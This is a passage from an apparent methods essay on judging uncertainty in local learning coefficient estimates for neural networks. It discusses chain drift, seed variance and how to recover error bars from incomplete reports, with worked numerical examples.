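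The paper also reports a drift check on 25 checkpoints, which compared the average over the first tenth of the retained draws with the average over the last half. The difference was below 1% for 16 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. These percentages seem to describe the loss, in which case the drift is a larger share of the LLC. If the loss were 0.40 at the checkpoint and averaged 0.50 along the chain, a 1% drift would be 0.005, or 5% of the 0.10 rise that the LLC estimate is based on. An error bar based on the scatter between eight chains would not include drift that all eight share.

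The number of chains matters for Lakkapragada's modular addition networks, even with 168 runs. Lakkapragada plotted the time each network took to grok against its change in free energy, which is the total loss plus the LLC times log *n*, and found a weak relationship. With about 1,124 training examples, log *n* is about 7, so an error of 1 in the LLC shifts the free energy by about 7. Chain noise may have weakened the relationship, but a reader can't estimate by how much without the number of chains or their scatter.

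The polynomial experiment used a new random polynomial, new data and a new training run for each repetition, so its standard deviation combines all of these with the chain noise. It can't reveal an error that affects all ten repetitions in the same way, and there probably was one, because the estimates were lower than theory predicts. Two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have identical coefficients, which contradicts Lakkapragada's explanation that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different coefficients produce the same function.

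The estimator is a more likely cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, $x^{20}$ never exceeds about one millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. The localisation term then limits how far that coefficient moves, so the coefficient contributes almost 0 to the estimate instead of 1/2. For degrees of 500 and above, the 500 data points also can't determine all the coefficients.

Sometimes the relevant details are far from the plot. Wang and colleagues plot LLC curves for individual attention heads, but their captions don't define an error bar. They list the sampler settings in one appendix and discuss other seeds in another. In their main network, heads with similar functions have similar LLC curves. But the eight heads in the second layer all come from one run, so they are not eight replicates. Only the other seeds can show whether the same grouping appears in other networks.

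Averages without spread also appear in studies of other metrics. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, compare two measures during grokking. The first measures how tightly a network groups its internal activations by category, and the second measures how sharply the loss curves around the weights. In curves averaged over three seeds, the first starts to fall before the network generalises, and the second falls when generalisation begins. The caption doesn't give the variation between seeds or show whether every run had this order. Even if all three did, the Wilson interval for the fraction of runs with that order would be 44% to 100%.

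### Recovering an error bar from an incomplete report

If a paper gives the standard deviation across $C$ independent chains, dividing that by $\sqrt{C}$ gives the standard error of their average. If it gives the standard deviation across draws, the divisor is the square root of the effective sample size. With 1,500 draws and the autocorrelation time of 39.5 from the earlier example, this divisor is about 6, whereas $\sqrt{1500}$ is about 39.

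When a caption doesn't identify the error bar, it is safer to treat it as a standard error if the claim is that two checkpoints differ. If the bar is really a standard deviation over eight chains, the true standard error is 2.8 times smaller and the evidence for a difference is stronger than it looks. For a claim that two checkpoints agree, it is safer to treat the bar as a standard deviation and divide it by the square root of the number of chains.

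If a paper gives only the run means, their standard deviation (3.5 in the worked example) is an upper estimate of the variation between networks, because it includes some chain noise. That estimate is uncertain. For five normally distributed run means, multiplying it by 2.37 gives a 95% upper limit, which is 8.4 in the example. With 100 runs, the multiplier is 1.13. The limit also holds if all runs shared sampler seeds, although the standard error of the average would then be too small.

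If a plot shows a separate line for each run but no numbers, the range at one step gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation across runs. The range of five normal values averages 2.33 standard deviations. The run means in the example range from 40 to 49, so the estimate is 9/2.33 = 3.9, close to the calculated 3.5.

When each setting has only one plotted point, the scatter around a fitted line can be used to estimate the noise in each point. Lakkapragada also measured the LLC of autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, and found that it rose almost linearly with the dimension of the data. A fitted line explained 99.8% of the variance. If the dimensions were evenly spaced, the points scattered around the line by a little over 1% of the full range of LLC values. This is an upper estimate of the noise, because any real curvature adds to the scatter. If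 each point averages ten networks, as in the polynomial experiment, individual networks would scatter about three times as much.

The networks trained on different numbers of regression tasks may also give a rough idea of how much retraining changes the LLC. Ten of them, with at least 362 tasks each, ended up close to the same solution, and their LLC estimates approach a common value. The scatter among these ten estimates could overstate the variation from retraining, because the number of tasks may still have some effect, or understate it, because all ten networks started from the same initial weights.

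None of these methods can estimate seed variance from a single run at a single setting. A result may come from only one run if the table of settings lists a single seed, if the paper gives the number of chains but not the number of runs, or if the word "seeds" appears only in the description of the sampler. A result from one run shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often it occurs or how much it varies.

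A reader can still use a seed variance from a similar study if they state that assumption. Suppose a paper trains one network with each of two procedures, runs four chains on each, and finds LLC estimates that differ by 6. If the variances in the worked example apply and the procedures are equivalent, the difference between two such networks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 12.5} = 5$. About 23% of such comparisons would then produce a difference of 6 or more by chance, however small the error bars from the chains are.
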